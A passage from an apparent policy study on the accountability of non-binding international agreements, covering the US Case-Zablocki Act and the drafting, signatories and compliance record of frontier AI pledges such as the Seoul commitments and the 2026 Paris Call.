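Britain has a similar internal review, and its guidance asks departments to consult each other on a memorandum as they would on a treaty. In both countries, officials have to answer to other officials for a non-binding text. This helps keep foreign policy consistent, but it gives legislators and the public nothing to read. Bradley and colleagues found little legislative involvement in most of the countries they surveyed.

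### What 3,000 American agreements show

Nobody, including the government, had a full list of American non-binding agreements, so Bradley and two colleagues built two databases. One holds more than 800 joint statements and communiqués from the White House and the State Department. The other holds more than 2,400 formal agreements, such as memoranda of understanding. Eleven agencies had large collections online. To get more agreements, they filed 23 freedom of information requests and sued the Departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security.

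The formal agreements came from 34 agencies. The State Department, which is responsible for foreign policy, took part in only 252 of them, about a tenth, so it may not have known about many of the rest. More than half of the agreements provide for cooperation between regulators, and more than half for exchanging information. Their number grew over three decades while the number of binding agreements fell.

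A non-binding agreement can have almost the same content as a binding one. In 2013 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made arrangements with Vietnam and Australia to exchange information on nuclear safety. The State Department reported the Vietnamese arrangement to Congress as a binding agreement. Bradley and colleagues obtained the Australian one through a request for non-binding agreements. The two texts differ little, but the duty to tell Congress applied only to the binding one.

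The databases have large gaps. The Defense Department alone identified more than 6,000 documents that might fit the request, and had handed over only several hundred when the study went to press. Most agencies keep no central collection, and their older records are harder to find, so the databases may exaggerate the growth in non-binding agreements over time. But nearly all the officials interviewed said their agencies were relying more on such agreements.

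The interviews also suggest that agencies are not mainly trying to hide something. Many agreements were not made public because no law or procedure required officials to disclose them. Some antitrust officials even liked publicity, since visible cooperation between regulators may encourage companies to obey the rules. The Iran deal was a deliberate way to bypass the Senate, but the same is probably not true of a memorandum on aircraft de-icing.

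### The Case-Zablocki Act since 2023

Congress amended the Act in December 2022, and the changes took effect in September 2023. Each month, the Secretary of State must now send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the text of every "qualifying non-binding instrument" and the legal authority for it. The department must also publish most of these texts, at least every 120 days, so the public can read them, though it is Congress that can demand answers about them. A Senate committee explained in the Congressional Record (2022) that diplomacy requires "accountability to Congress" and, as far as appropriate, "transparency for the public".

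A non-binding instrument qualifies if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy, or if the chair or the senior opposition member of either committee asks for it in writing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate committee made such a request in April 2025 for the government's arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States. The Secretary of State sent the text the next month. But legislators can ask only about deals they have heard of, and the Act exempts everything concluded under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies.

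Bradley and colleagues' fear that the State Department would read "significant" narrowly now looks exaggerated. The department's yearly digest of important legal developments had covered only 112 formal non-binding agreements between 1989 and 2019, fewer than four a year. But Hollis (2026) writes in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* that the department reported 88 non-binding instruments in the first 18 months, about 16 times the digest's yearly rate. The military exemption may be the larger gap.

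The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, checked how the department had handled these reports. The figures below combine Hollis's count with GAO's *International Commitments* (2026). The last two rows are estimates from a sample of the texts the department had to publish.

| October 2023 to March 2025 | Binding agreements | Non-binding instruments |
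|---|---|---|
| Reported to Congress | 223 | 88 |
| Share reported late | 30% | 25% |
| Published by July 2025 | 77% | 100% |
| Published within 120 days | 38% | 78% |

The State Department was more punctual with non-binding texts than with binding ones, so legal force does not guarantee openness. But these percentages cover only instruments that agencies chose to submit. Each month the department asks agencies to reply only if they have something to report, so an agency that wrongly judged its agreement insignificant would not appear in the table. By May 2026 the department had also not set up the channel that the law requires for staff to report breaches.

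The department accepted five of GAO's seven recommendations. One of the two it rejected would have made agencies confirm that their submissions were complete.

Hollis, who used to work in the State Department's treaty office, argues that compliance has worsened since March 2025. The article appeared in Lawfare, which is not a neutral venue because its publisher is suing the department over late and missing texts. But on 31 August 2026, a federal court allowed most of that case to proceed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court accepted that a publisher is injured when it can't get information that the law requires the government to disclose. Courts have often refused to hear challenges to foreign policy decisions because the plaintiff had no such injury.

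The Cato Institute (2026) objects that transparency is not consent. The Act gives Congress no vote on a non-binding text, and the consequences of a bad report depend on what legislators do with it. In 1988–89 and again in 2005–07, Congress withheld funding connected with binding agreements that the department had reported late.

### Do AI declarations and company pledges count?

Some AI declarations qualify under the Act. The Congressional Research Service lists a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI among the instruments for which the State Department has published its legal authority. Its military subject did not exempt it, because the exemption depends on whose legal powers an agency uses. The United States agreed the G7's Hiroshima code with foreign governments a month after the amendment took effect, so the code could also qualify, but only if officials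 judged it significant or a senior committee member asked for it.

Pledges by AI companies mostly fall outside the U.S. reporting requirement for non-binding instruments. The definition in the U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions* requires a foreign counterpart, which may be a government, an international organisation or a foreign entity, "including non-state actors". A promise that American companies make only to the White House has no foreign counterpart. If they make a promise to the British government, the United States is not a participant, so federal agencies have nothing to report. But a text that the American government agreed with a French developer could qualify.

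The Act does not cover companies' pledges, but companies usually announce them, which limits what the public loses. The Act would require disclosure of the legal basis for the government's part in a pledge, which an announcement doesn't include. Even the Act would not reveal earlier drafts or who proposed the wording. Congress can still call executives to testify, but it must decide to do so in each case.

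### Regulators and their domestic publics

Defenders of informal networks deny that such networks are less accountable than the alternatives. Anne-Marie Slaughter, whose argument Pauwelyn and colleagues summarise, compares the networks with international organisations. When states create an organisation, they delegate authority to a separate body, which can make decisions that some members dislike. A network of regulators has no such body. Each regulator brings its position from home, takes the result back, and remains subject to its own country's law, ministers and parliament, so fewer steps separate the decision from the voters.

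Domestic institutions can, to some extent, hold the people who write non-binding rules to account. Legislators can question a bank supervisor from their own country who signs a bad guideline in Basel, though an official in a distant secretariat may never meet a legislator. If the guideline needs domestic rules to take effect, the country's usual procedures for making those rules apply before the guideline affects anyone.

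But a short chain can also be weak. Legislatures make many regulators independent so that politicians can't direct them. Roger's research on informal organisations suggests that such agencies prefer informality partly because it keeps legislators and diplomats out of their affairs. The American databases also suggest that the chain is weak, since a regulator can hardly be answerable to Congress for an agreement that neither Congress nor the State Department has seen. Slaughter also conceded in an earlier essay that a network is more a process than an entity, which makes it hard to control by the usual democratic means.

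In a 2008 paper that Pauwelyn and colleagues cite, the administrative law scholar Richard Stewart argues that the problem is often a different one, "disproportionate accountability to some interests and inadequate responsiveness to others". Well-organised financial and business groups do especially well in opaque, informal negotiations, while weaker states and scattered groups, such as consumers, face what Stewart calls "disregard".

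Slaughter and Stewart could both be right, because a network could be more accountable to domestic publics than an international organisation and still disregard everyone else. But Stewart's point does show that strengthening accountability at home may not help outsiders, and might even hurt them. For example, legislators might press a supervisor to protect the country's banks in talks on a lending code. If the supervisor obeys, it has become more accountable at home, but borrowers abroad may face worse terms. The banks are also more likely than their customers at home to know about the talks.

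### Four remedies

Publication is the simplest remedy, and it helps outsiders as much as citizens. A campaigner in Nairobi has the same access to the State Department's website as one in Chicago, though GAO found the site hard to use. The department spreads the texts and their legal authorities over four pages, with no way to search them all by country or subject.

Bradley and colleagues consider the objection that publicity would drive officials to make deals by telephone. They doubt this would happen often, because a shared text is useful to an agency's staff and their successors. But some deals may depend on secrecy and would become harder to make. A legal duty may also achieve little if nobody enforces it. Spain passed a law in 2014 requiring a public register of non-binding agreements, and the register still didn't exist in 2023.

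Publication also usually comes too late to change the text. **Notice and comment** is meant to solve this by having an agency publish a draft or its negotiating aims, invite responses and consider them before it commits itself. Congress requires the Food and Drug Administration to follow this procedure for American objectives in Codex, the food-standards body. Pauwelyn and colleagues report that the agency also applies its domestic comment procedure to its position on guidelines from the international network of drug regulators.

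This remedy can improve inclusion as well as accountability, but it favours groups that monitor official notices and can write a technical reply. If regulators all consult at home only after the network has settled a draft, each may also find it hard to reopen the text for its own commenters. Governments could instead consult legislators early. The Swiss government promised in 2019 to do this more often, after a dispute over a non-binding UN compact on migration, but warned that parliament could not take part in every soft-law project.

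An agency can receive comments and ignore them all, so it should also have to give reasons for its decisions. Pauwelyn and colleagues want those reasons to cover the options a body rejected and the issues it kept off the agenda. This would particularly help the neglected groups Stewart describes, because an agency has to read an objection before it can explain why it dismissed it.

The Case-Zablocki Act shows that a duty to give reasons can easily become a formality unless someone can reject bad ones. The Act requires a "detailed description" of the legal authority behind each non-binding instrument. In every statement published up to July 2026, the State Department cited only the president's constitutional power to conduct diplomacy, in the same standard words. For binding agreements, it generally cited specific laws, treaties or parts of the Constitution. GAO found that the department's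 form for agencies had no question about legal authority.

That is the argument for **review by outsiders**, such as courts, auditors or an ombudsman. GAO's audit revealed the standard wording, and the Lawfare case may lead to an order to publish missing texts. Neither the auditor nor the court decides whether an agreement was wise or fair to the people it affects. Where a network directly affects individual rights, for example by listing someone as a terrorist, Pauwelyn and colleagues regard some form of judicial or administrative redress as the minimum.

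Review also has drawbacks. A network that has to satisfy many reviewers may receive contradictory demands and loses some of the speed that made informality attractive. Review does not necessarily favour the weak either. In the dispute over ".amazon", the review panel sided with the company against the governments that had objected. An ombudsman is cheaper to use than a tribunal. The European Ombudsman, for example, is free for complainants but can only recommend changes.

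## Frontier AI commitments: who was invited, who drafted and who signed

When governments and companies announce a pledge on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time), they usually publish the list of signatories immediately. They seldom publish earlier drafts or explain who proposed which words. Readers can therefore easily compare how many signed each text and who they were, but have to infer who had a say in it from the invitations, the wording and who was absent.

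### Eight texts since 2023

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, gave the White House voluntary commitments on testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined the following year. The White House announced that it had consulted 20 other governments, among them Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Those governments had some access before the text was final, but the White House did not say in its announcement whether they changed anything.

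Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the resulting Bletchley Declaration. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, without China, agreed to cooperate on testing models before release. The larger group could all endorse a general statement about risk, but the practical work went to governments that were mostly allies already.

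The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more followed. They included Google and Meta, but also Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Each signatory would therefore write the most important part of the text itself, after signing.

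At the Paris summit of February 2025, governments signed a broader statement on open, inclusive and ethical AI. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 signatory countries, including China, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Reuters reporters Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill noted that the French presidency expected that more countries might sign later, so other counts may differ.

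The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. According to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, the British government complained that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that over-regulation could hold the industry back. Britain gave vagueness as a reason not to sign, although supporters of soft law tend to assume that vague wording attracts signatures.

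A year later, 88 countries and international organisations, this time including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the declaration from India's summit in New Delhi. The declaration mostly concerned access to AI, economic benefits and voluntary cooperation. About a hundred UN members had still not endorsed it.

| Text | Date | Who prepared or convened it | Signatories or supporters | Some who stayed out |
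|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | US government and seven companies | 16 companies by July 2024 | Chinese developers |
| Hiroshima code | October 2023 | G7 and EU | 66 members of the Friends Group by March 2026 | China |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Britain | 28 countries and the EU | Russia |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Britain and South Korea | 16 companies, later 20 | Alibaba, Baidu |
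| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | France and India | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | India | 88 countries and organisations | About a hundred UN members |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | Norway and Finland | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India |
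| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | France | Nine governments and nine companies | United States, China, Google, Meta |

The number of governments signing each text rose from 28 to more than 80 between 2023 and early 2026, then fell sharply for the two most recent texts. These two are also more specific about controlling the most capable models, so the fall fits the depth objection, that states join readily when a text requires little of them. It doesn't prove the objection, because the two texts have had less time to gather signatures, opened without a large summit, and remain open to new signatories.

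China signed at Bletchley and in Paris in 2025, so the absences don't show a fixed division between countries that accept voluntary texts and countries that reject them. Google and Meta signed in Seoul, where the companies promised not to deploy a model that was too dangerous. That promise went further than anything in the Paris Call.

### How the September call found its signatories

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, started the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Støre recruited at least one other leader, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, by text message. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Carney answered within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." That was too little time to negotiate the text, though Carney may have commented on the wording afterwards.

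Zeff and colleagues call the organisers a club of Western presidents and prime ministers. That describes how participants were invited better than it describes who joined. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the total at launch as 22 leaders from 20 countries. They included the leaders or foreign ministers of Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the total had reached 21 countries and the European Commission by the next day.

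The signatories made three requests, which appear in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026):

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
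- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

No company signed. The leaders were mostly asking other people to do something, which is much easier than promising to do it themselves, and few of the companies they had in mind are based in their countries. Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the absentees. Støre gave an opponent's explanation for the American absence, telling the Wall Street Journal that the American president seemed to care only about beating China.

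### Who met at the Élysée

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron convened the meeting that produced the Paris Call. Three days earlier, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that Macron had invited practitioners, researchers and people from industry. Macron later said that about fifty people attended, in Paris or by video, and described them as heads of state and government, leaders of the largest AI laboratories, researchers and experts.

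*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft among the participants. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part, but the United States did not sign. He therefore had a chance to influence the discussion without endorsing the outcome.

At the *invitation* step, the process looks like a club, because one host chose the guests. But the guests were more varied than at a G7 meeting, and companies could sign alongside governments. The absence of Google, Meta and China is harder to interpret, because they may have declined or the host may not have invited them.

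The participants may have discussed and adjusted the *agenda*, but they are unlikely to have set it on the day they met. The signatories declare that "today's discussions" showed consensus on a predictable regulatory framework, quick results on transparency and incidents, and rigorous evaluation. But the French presidency published the text that same evening, with detailed passages on topics such as whistleblowing and open-weight models, so most of it must have existed before the guests arrived.

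### Traces of the drafting

The published versions name no drafters, but small differences between them hint at how the text was drafted. In the Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) is the same except that it leaves out verification.

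The word "verification" matters because it means checking whether others keep their promises, which is one of the most contentious issues in arms control. Canada published a draft from either before someone added the word or after someone removed it, so the wording seems to have remained unsettled until very late. The signatories made no specific promise about verification in the rest of the text, so the dispute, if there was one, concerned a statement of priorities.

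The sentence on outside evaluation also seems to have been drafted by several people. In the full text, which appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to support evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The sentence then repeats "as appropriate" and adds that evaluation should be consistent with existing practices and arrangements. A single author would probably have needed only one of these conditions. Developers had the clearest interest in adding them, although a government that wanted to protect its own companies or testing agencies might have done so too.

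The *decision* required no vote. Anyone who disliked the text could refuse to sign it, which gave some participants much more influence than others. A declaration on frontier AI without OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft would have embarrassed its host, so their objections presumably carried weight. Bahrain's absence would have mattered less. The companies had the same bargaining position as the large states in the imaginary satellite code.

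### Nine governments and nine companies

Counts of the signatures differ. The list on the Prime Minister of Canada's website has six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations (LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri). Canada noted that the statement remained open to endorsements and the list was still changing.

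On 10 November, the Dutch government published a list of nine governments and nine companies. It added Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain to the governments on the earlier Canadian list. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Dutch government did not explain why Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list, was missing. Later that day, Stanciuc reported six countries and ten companies, apparently from the Canadian list.

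The best count is therefore nine governments and nine companies as of 10 November, though it is unclear whether Sakana AI withdrew or was left off the list by mistake. The three extra governments are easier to explain, because the declaration was open for others to join. The Dutch page lists all nine governments as having signed on 9 November, but those three don't appear in the first official list. They probably joined late, which makes it less likely that they helped with the wording.

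Only five of the nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had been among the 20 countries that launched the September call. The other 15, including Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, were not on the Paris list. The Paris Call brought in companies, which the Call for Control did not, but a smaller range of countries.

Cohere, Mistral AI and Synthesia are based in Canada, France and the United Kingdom, whose governments signed. The other six companies are based in the United States, Germany or Italy, whose governments did not. None of the nine governments that signed has primary authority over OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft.

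### What the signatories promised

The Paris Call combines promises with statements that the signatories merely recognise or acknowledge something.

| Subject | Who | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | To disclose them, with no date or stated audience |
| Independent evaluation | Developers | To support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
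| Shutting down a model | Developers | To have a way of doing so for operations "within their control", including during training |
| Internal governance | Developers | To work on a clear structure with independent oversight |
| Removal of safeguards from open models | Developers | To acknowledge the risk |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | To offer secure and confidential channels |
| Liability for large-scale damage | Governments | To recognise that legal frameworks need to clarify it |
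| Common evaluation framework | All | To establish one, with no date |
| Evaluation findings | All | To publish the "non-sensitive" ones in a standard format |
| Serious incidents | All | To recognise the value of better reporting and of exploring a cooperation mechanism |

The shutdown promise is among the firmest. It covers internal use as well as public products, so a developer couldn't comply by building an off switch only for its customers. But the words "within their control" exclude copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several signatories publish such models. They only acknowledge the problem of "abliteration", which means altering a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

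Two passages on outside evaluation are difficult to reconcile. In one, all signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, and to independent third-party evaluation. In the other, developers promise to support such evaluation only where appropriate. If a company released a new model without letting outsiders test it, a critic could cite the first passage, while the company could answer that the second deals specifically with developers and that testing was not appropriate.

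The standards depend on national authorities. A company whose home country has strict rules has promised to obey rules that already bind it, while a company whose home country has none may have nothing to comply with. The text doesn't specify which country's authority applies to a company that operates in many countries.

Governments made fewer promises than companies did. The clearest is that they should protect whistleblowers from legal or professional retaliation. On liability, they recognise a need to protect people who suffer large-scale harm, including across borders, but they also mention giving companies legal certainty "for their economic development". The only signatories representing injured people appear to be civil society groups that work mainly on AI policy and safety.

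Implementation therefore falls mostly to the signatories, who must decide what is appropriate, proportionate or sensitive. The text recognises a role for the network of government AI testing bodies in making evaluations comparable, but gives it no power to check whether signatories keep their promises.

The two 2026 texts suggest that wording softens when the companies that would have to act on it help write it. In September, leaders called for mandatory testing before release, whereas in November developers agreed to support evaluation where appropriate. The September signatories also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that would help with verification, while the November signatories saw value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

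Other reasons are possible. A demand is usually stronger than a promise on the same subject, and the two groups of governments were different. The softer text may also achieve more, because developers accepted at least some of it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic made no promise under the September call.

### The 118 countries

People concerned about who takes part in these talks often rely on one figure from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). In that report, the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven international AI initiatives and found that seven countries were party to all of them and 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none.

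The advisory body counted only initiatives outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019);
- the G20's AI principles (2019);
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI treaty (2022–2024);
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022), a group of mostly richer countries;
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023);
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023);
- the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit (2024).

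The list includes a statement by G7 ministers, so no country outside the G7 could have taken part in all seven items on it. The seven countries at the top are the G7's members: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States. That part of the finding results from how the list was chosen and tells us little about AI. Without the G7 statement, some other countries would probably have had a perfect score.

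The figure of 118 is more informative, since taking part in just one of the seven was enough to keep a country out of that group. But it would fall to almost zero if the sample included UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which its member states adopted together. The advisory body's rule excluded the recommendation because UNESCO is part of the UN system. The sample also leaves out regional texts such as the African Union's AI strategy, and a country did not count as taking part merely because it belonged to the EU or the African Union.

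The choice suited the advisory body's argument that the UN should fill gaps in AI governance. The count still fairly reflects who belonged to the main initiatives outside the UN, which had much of the influence over what companies and governments were doing about advanced AI. But it is a poor measure of how many countries had taken part in *any* international text on AI.

The count also treats governments that endorsed a text the same as those that helped write it. Governments in the treaty's drafting group had a chance to change its wording, while a government could adhere to the OECD's principles years after others had written them. Some countries outside the 118 may therefore have had no more say than those in it. If the advisory body had counted only governments that helped draft at least one of the texts, the excluded group would presumably have been larger.

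Participation has widened since 2024. Taking the UN's 193 members as the base, 75 countries had some involvement in the seven initiatives, and the New Delhi declaration alone has more supporters than that. The Friends Group of the Hiroshima process has grown, Kenya and South Africa joined the September call at its launch, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call. These additions extend the initiatives' reach, but they would do much less to reduce the number of countries that have never helped write an AI text, because most of the newcomers endorsed texts that a host government and its partners had prepared.

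### The UN's panel and Dialogue

The UN General Assembly responded to the problem by creating two bodies in August 2025, after the advisory body had proposed something similar. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where all governments can discuss policy with companies, researchers and civil society. It first took place in Geneva in July 2026.

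Every UN member could help negotiate the terms of both bodies, and the Assembly adopted them without a vote. But in February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats objected that the UN should not direct AI governance.

Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can direct anyone. The Assembly asked the panel for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it, and the Dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs instead of a negotiated text. Both exclude military uses of AI. These limits probably made it easier for so many states to agree, much as the Internet Governance Forum's lack of power makes it easy to welcome.

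Neither the Paris Call nor the UN's Dialogue is legally binding, but nine companies and nine governments made commitments in Paris, while a government can attend the Dialogue for years without making any. A country outside the Paris group can complain at the UN about how developers test their models, but it depends on someone with influence over the developers to take up the complaint.

The panel may give such countries more influence than the Dialogue does. If its 40 experts conclude that tests in English miss failures in other languages, later drafters will find that hard to ignore, even though the panel hasn't told them what to do. But that influence depends on who the experts are, and a panel of 40 can include every region but not every country. Most governments will again rely on experts from other countries to notice their problems.

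### Those who hold the technology and those it affects

Defenders of a small starting group can make a better case for frontier AI than for most technologies. Only a company that runs a model can shut it down, and only people with access to it can test it properly. A promise by 150 governments whose countries have no advanced developers would not stop any training runs. Developers also know which measures are feasible and can begin before any parliament passes a law. If the danger is as near as some of them warn, starting a few months earlier could matter more than having more signatories.

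This argument is a reason to include developers, but not to exclude others. Macron's meeting had about fifty participants, so it was not limited to the few who control the technology. Circulating a draft to, for example, the 20 countries of the September call would have taken little extra effort. If they had asked for incompatible changes, the host could still have ignored those requests, as the EU did with some comments on its space code.

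The Paris Call also falls short by the defenders' own test, because a club justified by its members' control of the technology is much less convincing when so much of that control lies elsewhere. The United States and China, which did not sign, have more authority over frontier developers than any of the nine signatory governments. Google, which also did not sign, builds some of the most capable models. The Call's defenders can answer that waiting for Washington and Beijing would give each a veto, and that an agreement among willing companies is a start.

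Affected countries have a claim to be involved in drafting because, as the signatories state, the risks of frontier models are "inherently global". For example, a hospital in Freetown might use an American model to decide which patients need urgent care. The model might perform well in English but misunderstand symptoms that patients describe in Krio, the most widely spoken language in Sierra Leone. The developer may never discover this from its own tests, so the drafters need to hear from Sierra Leone's government, doctors and patients.

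That claim is stronger on some subjects than on others. Patients in Freetown have little to add on how to engineer a shutdown mechanism, but a great deal to add on what counts as a serious incident, who receives the report, and who pays when harm crosses a border. The Paris signatories left these questions open, so countries that missed the drafting could still help answer them. That will be harder if the first nine governments and nine companies agree on how to classify incidents and then treat their system as a starting point for everyone else, as happened with the cyber norms.

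Michal Natorski, a scholar of AI governance, argues that states still decide, however many companies and experts take part in the talks. Much of the record supports this. Governments hosted the summits, Macron chose the guests at the Élysée, and states voted on the members of the UN panel. In Paris, companies promised to follow standards that national authorities set or recognise.

Natorski's argument is less persuasive for the content of company pledges, because the companies decided what they were willing to promise, even though states decided who met and which governments took part. No signatory government could have ordered OpenAI to accept a clause in the Paris Call, so the company's consent mattered as much as the host's. Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI signed despite the American government's absence.

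## Frontier AI commitments: whether they are kept, and who has a say when they become law

No regulator checks whether OpenAI or Microsoft does what it promised in a text like the Paris Call. Outside researchers try to check, relying mostly on what the companies publish. Their findings help show who shapes a rule, because a company that can reinterpret or drop a promise still controls its content after signing. That control should shrink when a legislature turns the promise into law, unless the law copies what the companies wrote.

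### Scoring the White House commitments

The most detailed check covers the eight commitments that companies made to the White House from July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. One commitment was to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. It became three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

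Two of the researchers separately scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score in the final version of the study is 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the results, so the companies could document about half of what they had promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for securing model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, and no company got credit for helping citizens understand the technology.

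The seven companies that signed in July 2023 had a chance to shape the text, which the White House agreed with them, and they averaged 69%. The eight that only endorsed it in September averaged about 45%. Wang and colleagues think the commitments probably fitted the first group's business practices better, though that group may have been more committed. Companies that sign a text written for others can end up with promises that make little sense for them. For example, some later signatories promised to secure model weights although they mostly don't develop models.

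### What scoring by disclosure can miss

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that guards its weights well but never discusses its security would score zero. It may have good reason to keep quiet, since details could help a thief. The 17% score therefore reflects both how secure companies are and how open they are about their security.

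Disclosure can also make a company look better than it is. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them make no models that produce either. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%.

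The overall score also counts every indicator equally. Public reporting has seven indicators and the security of model weights has three, so a company could improve its score considerably by writing better documentation, without making its models safer.

A score can't show that the pledge changed anything, either. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done about each commitment, for example six months after signing, and make clear what they would not have done without the pledge.

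More disclosure would not always show whether a company had kept its promises, because some promises are too vague to break. For example, the companies promised to reward outsiders who find flaws in their systems. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks the companies' safety work, said that even a reward scheme that excluded many problems with the models "arguably complies".

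### The Seoul commitments two years on

Part of the Seoul commitments is easier to check. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, explaining how the company would test for severe risks and respond to any it found. That month, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the 16 original signatories had not fully kept the promise.

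By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Six had published nothing, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and all three Chinese signatories. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on devices.

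The main evidence from 2026 is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on information available by early June. Seven of them had signed the commitments in Seoul. Of these, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published frameworks, but Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu AI) had not, more than a year after the deadline.

In their strongest promise in Seoul, the signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all since weakened or dropped their own pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic, for example, had promised to pause, but since version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 it has promised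 only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. METR's *Published company policies* lists three more versions by the end of May.

The Seoul promise, as quoted, makes no exception for competitors, so these changes seem to conflict with it. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a company that wants to release a riskier model can redefine what it considers intolerable and say it has kept the promise.

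Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a company has followed its current framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated all 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria and found that many commitments were too vague to determine whether a company had kept them.

In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 the company released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Model Republic asked in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* whether Google had published new risk evaluations, and a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. A court or regulator would normally decide whether a large gain from the same underlying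 model counts as a material increase, but no independent body could rule on this before the release.

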